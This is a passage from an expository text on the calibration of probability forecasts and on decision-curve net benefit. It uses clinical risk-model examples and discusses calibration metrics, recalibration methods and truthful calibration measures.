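Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply this formula to ovarian tumours. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, which they estimate at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that surgeons find and treat, 5 for an unnecessary operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The gain is then 80 and the harm is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

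A purely statistical criterion can give a very different threshold. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, the threshold that minimised misclassifications was 31%. Choosing it would mean treating a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. Raising the threshold from 6% to 31% reduces the share of cancers that the ADNEX model flags from 98% to 88%, and the share of benign tumours it flags from 39% to 15%.

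The threshold also varies between decisions and between people. Invasive surgery needs a higher threshold than a scan, and where specialists have long waiting lists, a false alarm does more harm because it delays someone else's treatment. Official thresholds change too: in 2013 American heart associations lowered theirs for preventing cardiovascular disease, and the US Preventive Services Task Force then raised it. For advanced ovarian surgery, clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

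The derivation assumes that $p$ is the frequency with which such patients have cancer. If a model assigns a probability of 5% to patients of whom 12% have cancer, a doctor with a threshold of 6% will not operate on them, even though by her own threshold she should.

### Net benefit

Call a case *flagged* if its forecast is at or above the threshold. Let $TP$ be the number of flagged cases with the event, $FP$ the number without it, and $n$ the number of cases in the record. The net benefit is

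$$\text{NB}(t)=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Net benefit weights each false positive by the harm-to-gain ratio derived above. At a threshold of 20% this ratio is 1/4, so four unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer. A net benefit of 0.10 is equivalent to correctly acting on 10 events per 100 cases with no false positives.

Two simple policies need no forecasts. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of 0. Acting on everybody has a net benefit of

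$$\text{NB}_{\text{all}}(t)=\frac{\bar d-t}{1-t},$$

where $\bar d$ is the overall event frequency. This is positive for thresholds below $\bar d$ and negative above it. The highest possible net benefit is $\bar d$, which requires flagging every event and nothing else. A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold for the forecasts and for both policies. A model is *harmful* at a threshold if its net benefit there is lower than that of either policy.

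### Two conditions for useful forecasts

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit in a form that makes its connection to calibration clear. Let $s$ be the share of cases flagged and $r$ the event rate among them. Then $TP/n = sr$ and $FP/n = s(1-r)$, so

$$\text{NB}(t)=sr-s(1-r)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{s}{1-t}\,(r-t).$$

Forecasts therefore beat acting on nobody only if the event rate among the flagged cases is higher than the threshold.

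The comparison with acting on everybody depends on the other cases. Let $u$ be the event rate among the unflagged cases. Since $\bar d = sr+(1-s)u$, subtracting the two net benefits gives

$$\text{NB}(t)-\text{NB}_{\text{all}}(t)=\frac{1-s}{1-t}\,(t-u).$$

Using the forecasts is better than acting on every case only if the event rate among the unflagged cases is below the threshold. If the rate is above the threshold, the user would have done better to act on those cases too.

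These conditions are much weaker than calibration. With a threshold of 30%, the event rate in the flagged group can be 40% or 80%, and the forecasts in that group need not be accurate. If the forecasts are calibrated in Yates's sense, both conditions hold in the long run, apart from possible ties, because the flagged group's event rate is an average of forecasts that are all at least $t$, and the unflagged group's is an average of forecasts that are all below $t$. Hoessly adds that this guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so a calibrated model can still be harmful within a subgroup.

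A calibration slope of 1 does not guarantee that following the assessments is at least as good as acting on everybody or on nobody, as Van Calster and colleagues pointed out in 2016. The assessor in the opening section had a slope of 1.00, but the event happened in 77% of the cases given 80% and 23% of those given 20%. Following this assessor is worse than acting on nobody at a threshold of 78%, and worse than acting on everybody at a threshold of 21%.

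The factor $s/(1-t)$ explains why decision curves often flatten out near zero at high thresholds. Few cases are flagged there, so net benefit is small even if nearly all of them have the event. Hoessly suggests plotting $r$ next to the decision curve, because doctors already know it as the positive predictive value. One example is a model for seriously ill hospital patients that uses only age and blood pressure. The event rate among its flagged patients stayed above the threshold for thresholds up to about 62%. But at thresholds between about 10% and 23%, the model did worse than acting on everybody, because too many of the patients it left unflagged had the event.

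### A against B at three thresholds

A discriminates better than B, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.65. The table shows what happens when a user applies three thresholds to their 200 cases.

| | Threshold 12% | Threshold 30% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged by A | 120 | 120 | 50 |
| Event rate, flagged by A | 52% | 52% | 66% |
| Event rate, not flagged by A | 15% | 15% | 27% |
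| Cases flagged by B | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| **Net benefit of A** | 0.270 | 0.186 | −0.033 |
| **Net benefit of B** | 0.284 | 0.143 | 0 |
| Net benefit of acting on everybody | 0.284 | 0.100 | −1.100 |

A wins at 30%, and B wins at 12% and 70%.

At 70%, A flags 50 cases, of which 33 have the event. Each of the 17 false positives cancels out 7/3 true positives, so together they cancel out about 40, more than the 33 A found. The identity gives the same result, $(0.25/0.30)\times(0.66-0.70)=-0.033$. A's forecasts of 70% and 90% put these cases at or above the threshold, but their event rate as a group is 66%, which is below it.

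At a threshold of 12%, the problem is the 80 cases to which A gave 10%. Not acting on them avoids 68 false positives, which are worth about 9 true positives at this threshold, but misses 12 events.

B's forecasts, 25% and 55%, are both above 12% and below 70%, so B's user acts on everybody at the 12% threshold and on nobody at the 70% threshold. The decisions don't distinguish between cases at either threshold. B does better than A at both only because B's forecasts don't lead the user away from the right default policy.

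A's better Brier score is consistent with these losses. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the average loss from decisions at each threshold as a *Murphy curve*, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. The Brier score therefore gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1. A has the lower score because its average loss across all thresholds is smaller, even though its loss at 70% is larger.

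With only 200 cases, all three differences could be due to chance. Their paired standard errors are 0.018, 0.023 and 0.056, so only A's advantage at 30% comes close to significance (p ≈ 0.07). Two more events among A's 50 flagged cases would have brought A level with B at 70%. Hoessly recommends adding confidence bands to decision curves for this reason. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for the other performance measures but not for net benefit, where the value of these intervals is still debated.

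### Which kinds of miscalibration do harm

A's forecasts are too extreme. The event rate is 37%, and the forecasts do harm at one threshold below it and one above it. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, found the same pattern in simulations. They created populations of 500,000 cases with event rates of 1%, 20% or 70% and models with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They then distorted the correct probabilities by changing the calibration intercept or slope, which left the AUC unchanged.

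| Fault in the forecasts | Thresholds at which harm sometimes occurred | Better policy there |
|---|---|---|
| Too high overall | Above the event rate | Act on nobody |
| Too low overall | Below the event rate | Act on everybody |
| Too extreme (slope below 1) | Above the event rate | Act on nobody |
| | Below the event rate | Act on everybody |
| Too moderate (slope above 1) | None | |

Hoessly's conditions explain these results. When forecasts are too high, cases with a true risk below the threshold join the flagged group and lower its event rate. When forecasts are too low, cases with a true risk above the threshold stay in the unflagged group. By contrast, when forecasts are too moderate and the threshold is above the overall event rate, flagged cases have true probabilities even higher than their forecasts, so the flagged group's event rate exceeds the threshold.

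Miscalibration lowered net benefit even when it did no harm. The loss was smaller for models with better discrimination and for thresholds close to the event rate. Van Calster and Vickers also simulated adding a new marker to a well-calibrated model, which raised its AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. If the extended model's forecasts were too extreme or too moderate, it did worse than the original model at some thresholds on both sides of the event rate. A loss of calibration can therefore outweigh a small gain in discrimination.

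After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes from the abdomen, which does no good if the nodes contain only benign tissue. As an example from practice, Van Calster and Vickers fitted a model to predict benign tissue in 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope in the new patients was 0.53. Using the model was worse than assuming that every patient had benign tissue at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than assuming that none did at thresholds between 65% and 90%. The harm disappeared when they corrected the forecasts with a smooth calibration curve, although they fitted and tested that correction on the same 315 patients.

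They also found harmful models in other researchers' studies. A version of the Framingham heart-risk score overestimated ten-year risk among British patients. About 7% of the women and 9% of the men developed the disease it predicts within that time, and the score was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and higher. In a study of men referred for prostate biopsy, 41% of whom had cancer, one calculator underestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds below 41%, while another overestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds above 41%.

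### Miscalibration from balancing the training data

Some developers deliberately cause miscalibration so that users miss fewer events. If only a small share of the training cases have the event, a model may rarely give a probability above 50%, so a user who acts only above 50% will miss most events. Developers commonly respond by balancing the training data. They discard non-events at random, duplicate events, or generate artificial events by interpolating between real ones (a method called SMOTE).

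Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. They fitted logistic models to four-fifths of the women and evaluated them on the rest. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but balancing made the forecasts much too high. The calibration intercepts, close to 0 without balancing, fell to between −1.32 and −1.50. At those values, about 20% of the tumours given a 50% probability would be malignant. This is roughly the expected error, because balancing changes the odds of malignancy in the training data from about 1:4 to 1:1.

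The decision curves for the balanced models were below zero at thresholds of 30% and higher, which the AUC did not show. A doctor with such a threshold would have done better to act on nobody than to follow the models.

Balancing was also unnecessary. With a 50% threshold, the ordinary logistic model detected only 31% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, produced about the same mix of errors as balancing, without changing the probabilities. In further simulations, correcting the intercept after balancing removed the overestimation in almost every scenario. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues consider balancing followed by this correction worthwhile only if balancing improves discrimination, and they found no evidence that it does for logistic models. They did not test other kinds of model, such as random forests or neural networks.

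### A miscalibrated model that was still useful

ADNEX shows that a model can be clearly miscalibrated and still help with decisions. Its forecasts for the 894 women were too low overall (an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23), and its calibration curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere. Underestimation can do harm at thresholds below the event rate. Here 49% of the tumours were malignant, so that included all the reasonable thresholds, from 5% to 40%. Yet Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies throughout that range.

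The counts at the usual 10% threshold show why.

| | Women | Malignant tumours | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 578 | 414 | 72% |
| Not flagged | 316 | 20 | 6% |

ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. It would have spared 296 women with benign tumours an advanced operation and missed 20 malignant tumours. At this threshold each miss counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 misses offset 180 of the operations avoided, and the net gain was equivalent to avoiding 116. With an AUC of 0.91, ADNEX discriminated well enough that fewer than 10% of the tumours below the threshold were malignant. The model would have been harmful if 32 of the tumours in that group, instead of 20, had been malignant.

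The underestimation still affected decisions. ADNEX had a calibration intercept of 0.81, so the odds of malignancy were about 2.2 times those forecast. A forecast of 10% therefore corresponded to a risk of about 20%, and a surgeon who followed the 10% rule was acting at a higher risk than she intended. Van Calster and colleagues found that, given the relative harms of the two kinds of error implied by a 10% threshold, the best cut-off for ADNEX's uncorrected forecasts in these patients was 6%.

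They then recalibrated the model on the same patients. The calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal and sensitivity rose, but the share of correct classifications at the 10% threshold fell markedly. Using a 10% threshold means accepting several unnecessary operations to find one more cancer, whereas the share of correct classifications counts both kinds of error equally, so it fell even though the recalibration was an improvement.

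### The case for the miscalibrated forecaster

Yates's two market analysts are the strongest example of poor calibration mattering less than discrimination. Both always put the probability that stocks will rise at either 20% or 70%. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, because stocks always rise when he says 20% and never rise when he says 70%.

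Suppose each analyst gives his two forecasts equally often. Suppose also that an investor gains as much from a rise as she loses from a fall, so her threshold for buying is a 50% probability of a rise.

| How the investor uses the forecasts | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Buys when the first analyst says 70% | 0.2 |
| Buys when the second analyst says 70% | −0.5 |
| Buys when the second analyst says 20% | 0.5 |

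The second analyst's forecasts are worth more than the first's if the investor reverses them, but ruinous if she takes them at face value. Yates preferred the second analyst. He regarded discrimination as the more fundamental skill, and calibration as a matter of attaching the right numerical labels. His preference is right only for an investor who knows how to correct the labels herself.

An investor could learn to do so from the analyst's past forecasts. If his 70% forecasts were calibrated and independent, the chance that five in a row would be followed by falls is about 0.2%, so a short record would expose the reversal. A patient who gets one number from an online calculator has no such record, and neither does a doctor whose hospital has only just started using a model. They have to take the probability at face value, so skill like the second analyst's is worthless to them.

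Real assessors are rarely so extreme. The correction is usually modest, such as reading A's 90% as 75%, and estimating it takes many more than five cases.

### Recalibration and what it requires

Recalibration does this translation for the user by replacing each forecast with a corrected value estimated from past cases. Replacing A's five forecasts with the observed frequencies (15%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 75%) has the following effect.

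| Threshold | A's original forecasts | A recalibrated | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.270 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| 30% | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| 70% | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0 |

At the 12% threshold, recalibrated A now flags everybody, as B does. At 70%, it flags only the 20 cases with a corrected forecast of 75%. The decisions at 30% stay the same, because recalibration moves no case across that threshold. The two-coefficient logistic curve fitted earlier would lead to the same decisions at all three thresholds.

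Recalibrated A also does at least as well as B at every other threshold, because both assessors are now calibrated and A discriminates better. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that, for two calibrated forecasters, the Murphy curves cross exactly as often as the ROC curves do. An ROC curve plots the share of events flagged against the share of non-events flagged as the threshold varies. A's ROC curve is never below B's. For example, A's forecasts of 50% and higher include 48 of the 74 events and 32 of the 126 non-events, whereas B's 55% forecasts include fewer events (44) and more non-events (36).

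However, relabelling B's two values cannot separate cases that B put in the same category. Similarly, Hoessly notes that correcting a model's miscalibration often requires only a statistical adjustment, but improving its discrimination usually requires better predictors or a new model.

A's improvement relies on hindsight, as does the relabelling in Murphy's decomposition. If the true event rate for A's 90% forecasts is 68% instead of 75%, recalibrated A will still do harm at a threshold of 70%. A fair test would estimate the corrections from one set of cases and calculate the net benefit on another.

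For decisions at a single threshold, the correction doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that a model has the highest net benefit among all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. The result assumes that the event rate rises with the forecast and that the corrections keep the cases in the same order, so it doesn't cover the second market analyst, whose forecasts have to be reversed. The data also have to come from the population in which people will use the model, with outcomes observed without the treatment under consideration.

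This works less well when there are few cases. The same paper simulated a model that underestimated risk near a threshold of 30% and overestimated it elsewhere. The model's standardised net benefit (net benefit divided by the event rate, with a maximum of 1) was 0.430. With 5,000 cases, ordinary logistic recalibration raised this to 0.455, and two methods that prioritise accuracy near the threshold raised it to about 0.50. With 500 cases, all three methods gave results between 0.446 and 0.458, so the specialised methods lost most of their advantage.

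American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins for people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 7.5%. Among 538 Black men in a long-running study, the official calculator predicted an average risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% had a cardiovascular event. Ordinary recalibration raised the standardised net benefit only from 0.175 to 0.179. Recalibration that gave more weight to men with risks near the threshold raised it to 0.304, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.59.

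The right correction also depends on how the model is miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2016 that logistic recalibration doesn't guarantee moderate calibration, so it may be necessary to re-estimate the model's coefficients. In one of their simulations, a model was no longer harmful at any threshold after a flexible recalibration based on 10 million patients. The true model still had a higher net benefit, because patients with the same original forecast get the same recalibrated one, even if their true risks differ.

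Recalibration shouldn't be automatic. A gap between forecasts and outcomes may come from a laboratory that measures a marker differently, or from a change in which patients a hospital admits. If the laboratory later changes its method back, a correction fitted in the meantime will make the forecasts wrong. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* advises looking for the cause first, and considering a new model if there are enough data to build one.

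## What a low calibration error does and does not guarantee

A low calibration error is useful only if analysts can estimate it from a finite record, it protects people who act on the forecasts, and assessors cannot lower it by giving worse forecasts. The expected calibration error (ECE) protects those people, but it is often impossible to estimate reliably and is easy to manipulate.

### Why the exact ECE protects decisions

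Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, considered a user who acts when the forecast reaches a threshold $t$. The user's loss is $t$ for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a missed event, the same ratio of harm to gain as in net benefit. They proved that using the forecasts as they are, rather than after the best possible correction, increases the average loss per case by at most the ECE.

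To see why, suppose the event happens with frequency $d$ among cases with the forecast $f$. The user makes the wrong decision about these cases only if the threshold $t$ lies between $f$ and $d$. The average loss per case is then $|t-d|$, which cannot exceed $|f-d|$. The average of $|f-d|$ over all cases is the ECE. If Assessor A's observed frequencies were the true ones, A's ECE of 0.06 would limit the loss to 0.06 per case. The actual loss would be 0.015 at a threshold of 70% and no more than 0.02 at any threshold.

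### Why nobody can estimate it in general

This guarantee applies to the exact ECE in the population. Estimating it is straightforward for an assessor like A, who uses five values, but not when almost every case has its own forecast. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the assessor reports each one exactly. No two forecasts are equal, so the observed frequency for each is either 0 or 1. The true ECE is zero, but the measured ECE averages about 0.48 however many cases there are.

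Grouping the forecasts gives a more sensible number, but it relies on the smoothness assumption discussed earlier. Chatterjee and Barber show how large the error can be without it. If forecasts can take any value around 50%, then for any method of estimating the squared ECE, there is a population in which the average estimate is wrong by at least about 0.125, no matter how many forecasts are recorded.

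Suppose every event in one population has a 50% chance. In a second population, the exact forecast determines the outcome, but in such a jagged pattern that events and non-events look randomly mixed. No forecast repeats, so records from the two populations look alike. The squared ECE is 0 in the first population and about 0.25 in the second. An estimate with the same average in both must therefore be off by at least about 0.125 on average in one of them.

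Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, which multiplies the errors of neighbouring cases, still estimates the squared ECE. They proved that its expected value never exceeds the squared ECE and falls short of it by at most $(1+V)/n$. Here $V$ is the total up-and-down movement of the gap between forecast and event frequency. If a model's forecasts shift steadily from 5 points too low to 15 points too high, $V$ is 0.2, and the shortfall with 1,000 cases is at most 0.0012. With 200 cases the limit is 0.006, more than A's whole reliability score. Analysts don't know $V$, so they still have to assume it is moderate, which is often reasonable for a fitted model.

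### Forecasts just either side of 75%

Another response is to measure something easier. *Distance from calibration*, which Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Analysts can estimate it without assumptions about the calibration curve. However, Rossellini and colleagues show that forecasts can be extremely close to calibration and still lead to terrible decisions. With 100 cases, their example looks like this:

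| Forecast | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 75 | 75 |
| 76% | 25 | 0 |

Changing every forecast to 75% would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.01. But a user with a threshold of 75% acts on the 25 cases without the event and doesn't act on the 75 with it, so every decision is wrong. The loss is (25 × 0.75 + 75 × 0.25)/100 = 0.375 per case, twice what it would be if every forecast were 75%. Moving both forecasts closer to 75% could make the distance arbitrarily small, but every decision would still be wrong.

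The ECE is 0.385 here, so it does give a warning. Błasiok and colleagues used a similar example to argue against the ECE, because they thought a calibration measure shouldn't jump from 0 to 0.385 when the forecasts change by one point. Their objection is reasonable, but a one-point change can also reverse a decision made at a sharp threshold, and a measure that ignores such changes can't rule out errors in that decision.

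### Scoring intervals instead of single values

Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise called *Cutoff Calibration Error*. For a record, it is

$$\max_I \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,f_i\in I}(Y_i-f_i)\right|,$$

where $I$ can be any interval of forecasts. It equals the range of the running total used in the cumulative tests, divided by the number of cases. A's running total ranges from 0 to 6, so A's Cutoff Calibration Error is 6/200 = 0.03.

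A low Cutoff Calibration Error guarantees that the user could not gain much by moving the cut-off. Suppose the user acts on forecasts of at least $t$, but would do better to act on forecasts of at least $c$, where $c$ is below $t$. The two rules differ only for forecasts in the interval from $c$ up to $t$. Acting on one of those cases changes the loss by $t-Y$, so the gain from moving the cut-off is the sum of $Y-t$ over the interval. Every forecast $f$ in the interval is below $t$, so this gain is smaller than the sum of $Y-f$, which the Cutoff Calibration Error limits. The same argument works for a higher cut-off.

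The theorem covers all *monotone* rules, which switch between acting and not acting at most once as the forecast rises. These include reversed rules, such as buying only when Yates's second market analyst gives a low probability. A reversed rule can differ from the original on two intervals, one on each side of $t$, so the guaranteed limit is twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. In the example above, reversing the decisions saves 0.375, just under the limit of 2 × 0.195 = 0.39.

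| Measure | Value in the 74%/76% example | Can analysts estimate it without assumptions? | What a low value rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.385 | Not for continuous forecasts | A large gain from any correction |
| Distance from calibration | At most 0.01 | Yes | No kind of decision loss |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.195 | Yes | A large gain from a monotone rule |

The error in estimating Cutoff Calibration Error from $n$ cases shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ in every population. With 95% confidence, the proven limit on this error is about 0.22 for 10,000 cases, but that limit is very cautious, and chance errors are usually much smaller. For example, a perfectly calibrated assessor whose forecasts are about as spread out as A's would typically score about 0.006 on 10,000 cases.

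Rossellini and colleagues also ran 100 simulations in which they fitted a logistic model to 500 cases and varied how badly its formula suited the data. A low ECE and a low Cutoff Calibration Error went with small losses at a threshold of 35%, while distance from calibration was only loosely related to the loss. They proved that isotonic recalibration brings the Cutoff Calibration Error toward zero as the number of cases grows. Logistic recalibration may not do so, even with unlimited data.

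### Decisions with many options

Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to monotone rules by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, think the restriction gives up too much. Their suggestion that it leaves out systematic overconfidence seems too strong, since A's forecasts are overconfident, a rising correction fixes them, and the Cutoff Calibration Error detects the fault.

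Their objection is more convincing for decisions with many options. *Swap regret* is the most a user could have gained by replacing each action, every time they took it, with some other action. For users who take forecasts at face value, the upper bound that Cutoff Calibration Error gives on swap regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Suppose a model uses 100 values between 40% and 60% equally often, and the event frequency is alternately 20 points above and 20 points below the forecast. A user chooses a quantity $a$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to set aside, and loses $(a-Y)^2$. Setting $a$ equal to the forecast gives an average loss 0.04 higher than setting it to the true frequency. But the Cutoff Calibration Error is only 0.002, because neighbouring errors cancel in every interval.

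Bairaktari and colleagues proved that no calibration measure can both limit swap regret for every user who takes forecasts exactly at face value and shrink to zero as a calibrated assessor's record grows. If all the forecasts differ, such a user may take a different action in every case, and each action could then be improved separately in hindsight. They therefore ask users to round the forecasts before acting. In the 74%/76% example, rounding to the nearest 5% turns every forecast into 75%. The user then acts on everybody, which halves the loss.

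The measure *Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss* (SCDL) randomly rounds each forecast to a neighbouring multiple of $1/m$, keeping its average unchanged. It then estimates the largest payoff loss that the remaining miscalibration could cause in any decision. The final score uses whichever $m$ among 2, 4, 8 and so on best balances this loss against the rounding error $1/m$. If the score is $\alpha$ and payoffs range from 0 to 1, users who round forecasts in the same way have a swap regret of at most $4\alpha$, however many actions they can choose from.

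For calibrated assessors, the expected SCDL in a record of $n$ cases is at most of order $(\log n)/\sqrt n$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for a suitably binned ECE. This advantage may appear only in enormous records. If the unknown constants were equal, the SCDL bound would be smaller only once $n$ exceeded 20 million. In experiments, however, SCDL varied least between samples in most settings. It also tracked swap regret when the best correction was not monotone, whereas Cutoff Calibration Error did not.

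### Getting a better score with worse forecasts

All these guarantees take the forecasts as fixed, but assessors who know how they will be judged may change what they report. In Hartline and colleagues' example, an honest assessor has a measured ECE of about 0.48. If the same assessor ignores what she knows and always says 50%, the ECE over 100 cases averages about 0.04. Even a constant forecast of 51%, which is miscalibrated, does about as well. Grouping reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues proved that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the assessor's average forecast never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

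Assessors who learn each outcome before the next forecast can also use later forecasts to offset past errors. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) describe three blocks of cases in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. Suppose each block lasts 100 days, and the chance of rain each day is 50% in the first block, zero in the second and 100% in the third. The forecaster knows these probabilities.

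Suppose an honest forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on the first 100 of 300 days, then correctly forecasts 0% or 100% on the rest. If it rains on 55 of the first 100 days, her ECE is 0.017, entirely through bad luck. A strategic forecaster with the same information also says 50% on 10 days he knows will be dry. His 50% forecasts cover 110 days, 55 of them rainy, so his ECE is exactly 0. His Brier score is worse, though, at 0.092 compared with her 0.083.

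The Brier score resists both strategies because it is *proper*, which means that assessors can expect their best score by reporting their honest probabilities. If an assessor believes the probability is $p$ but reports $f$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $f=p$. The calibration part alone is not proper, because an assessor can reduce it while losing more in resolution than they gain in calibration. For the same reason, using a calibration score to check a fixed model is less risky than using it to pay forecasters or train models.

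### Truthful calibration measures

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) began a search for calibration measures that don't reward misreporting. A measure is *truthful* if reporting honest probabilities minimises its expected value. The Brier score is truthful but is not a calibration measure, because it doesn't approach zero for a calibrated assessor as the record grows.

A calibration measure built from proper scores may still reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses U-calibration, the largest regret across all bounded proper scores. Honest reporting is the best strategy for each score separately, but not for minimizing the largest regret, because the score with the largest regret depends on the outcomes.

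Hartline and colleagues found a perfectly truthful measure for assessors who give all their forecasts before learning any outcomes. Their *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) divides the forecasts at a random point $q$ between 0 and 1 and averages over all such points:

$$\text{ATB}=\frac{1}{N^2}\,E_q\!\left[\Big(\sum_{f_i<q}(f_i-Y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{f_i\ge q}(f_i-Y_i)\Big)^2\right].$$

If the true probabilities are $p_i$, the expected value of ATB is its formula with $p_i$ in place of $Y_i$, plus $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)/N^2$. The added term comes from chance and doesn't depend on what the assessor reports. The rest is zero if the assessor reports the true probabilities. The usual grouped score divides each group's squared total by the number of cases in the group, so using fewer groups reduces the contribution of chance. ATB omits that division, which removes the incentive to use fewer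 groups.

A's ATB is 0.00097 and B's is 0. B no longer benefits from using fewer categories, because the expected chance contribution is the same for two assessors who forecast the same cases. The difference is still subject to sampling error.

ATB gives knowledgeable assessors only a slight advantage. With 100 cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, an assessor who reports those probabilities would have an average error of 0.0024, compared with 0.0025 for one who always says 50%. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves more generally that truthful measures never give a more informative calibrated predictor a higher average error than a less informative one.

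Gokul and colleagues proved that when assessors learn the outcomes as they go, no measure can be perfectly truthful if it approaches zero for calibrated forecasts but not for miscalibrated ones. Suppose that 20 fair coin flips all come up tails and that the next 20 are certain to be heads. An honest forecaster switches from a 50% chance of heads to 100%, which leaves twenty 50% forecasts for flips that never came up heads. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% ends up with 20 heads in 40 flips and looks perfectly calibrated.

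This opportunity arises only about once in a million attempts, so planning to exploit it gains very little on average. Gokul and colleagues use this to construct measures that are almost truthful. They subtract an allowance for chance from an existing calibration error, then add a small multiple of the Brier score. For long records, no strategy can beat honest forecasting by more than a negligible amount.

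### Dawid's theorem and its critics

Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about what calibration shows long before this work. Dawid's 1982 theorem, described in the opening section, states that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome must be certain of their own long-run calibration. The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own beliefs, each error $Y-f$ has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand, including past errors. Under those beliefs, the average error over any admissible selection of days must therefore tend to zero.

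This troubled Dawid. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. The forecaster ought to suspect that the medians are too low. But a coherent forecaster had already taken all the earlier results into account when giving each median, and must regard the pattern as an extraordinary coincidence. Recalibrating would mean assigning two different probabilities to the same event on the same information. Dawid thought people should nonetheless treat their beliefs as tentatively as they would a statistical system, and revise or replace them if they fail. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts.

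In a published reply, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. He argued that a complete set of coherent beliefs would already include a response to every possible sequence of weather, data and scientific discoveries. No human could work out such a set, but someone who had would have no reason to change course when one of those sequences occurred. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite one. *The calibration question* suggests that a forecaster can reasonably attribute some bad results to luck, but must weigh this against the possibility that their knowledge is inadequate.

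Kadane's reply defends coherence as an ideal, but it is less useful to a real forecaster, whose beliefs are incomplete and who may have overlooked the possibility that occurred. Such a forecaster has good reason to look for a mistake after a long run of errors in one direction.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) offered calibration as a frequency-based justification for personal probabilities. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued against using it as a standard. He argued that in the long run, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion over another, because every coherent forecaster who receives feedback expects to achieve it. In the short run, he argued, it encourages forecasters to hedge by replacing the evidence about a particular case with the more predictable frequency in a larger group.

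A forecaster can sometimes lower her expected ECE by reporting probabilities she doesn't believe. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 80% on five days and 20% on five others. If she reports these probabilities, she can expect an ECE of about 0.13. If she reports 50% every day, she can expect an ECE of about 0.10, although her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25.

Seidenfeld's long-run argument is about what forecasters expect of themselves. Someone else can still compare their records and may find that one of two confident forecasters is badly calibrated. His short-run argument is harder to answer, and the recent results on truthfulness confirm it. The best response is to compare forecasters by a proper score and use calibration to find out what is wrong with their forecasts.

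### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), where they treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule will lose, because the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast will then be wrong by at least 50 points. So no coherent forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be calibrated on every possible sequence, even though the forecaster is certain of being calibrated on the sequence that will occur.

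The forecaster can win by randomising. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, explain that the opponent in this game may see everything except the forecaster's random choices. One simple method uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a running total of $Y-f$ for each:

1. If the total for some forecast value is zero, use that value.
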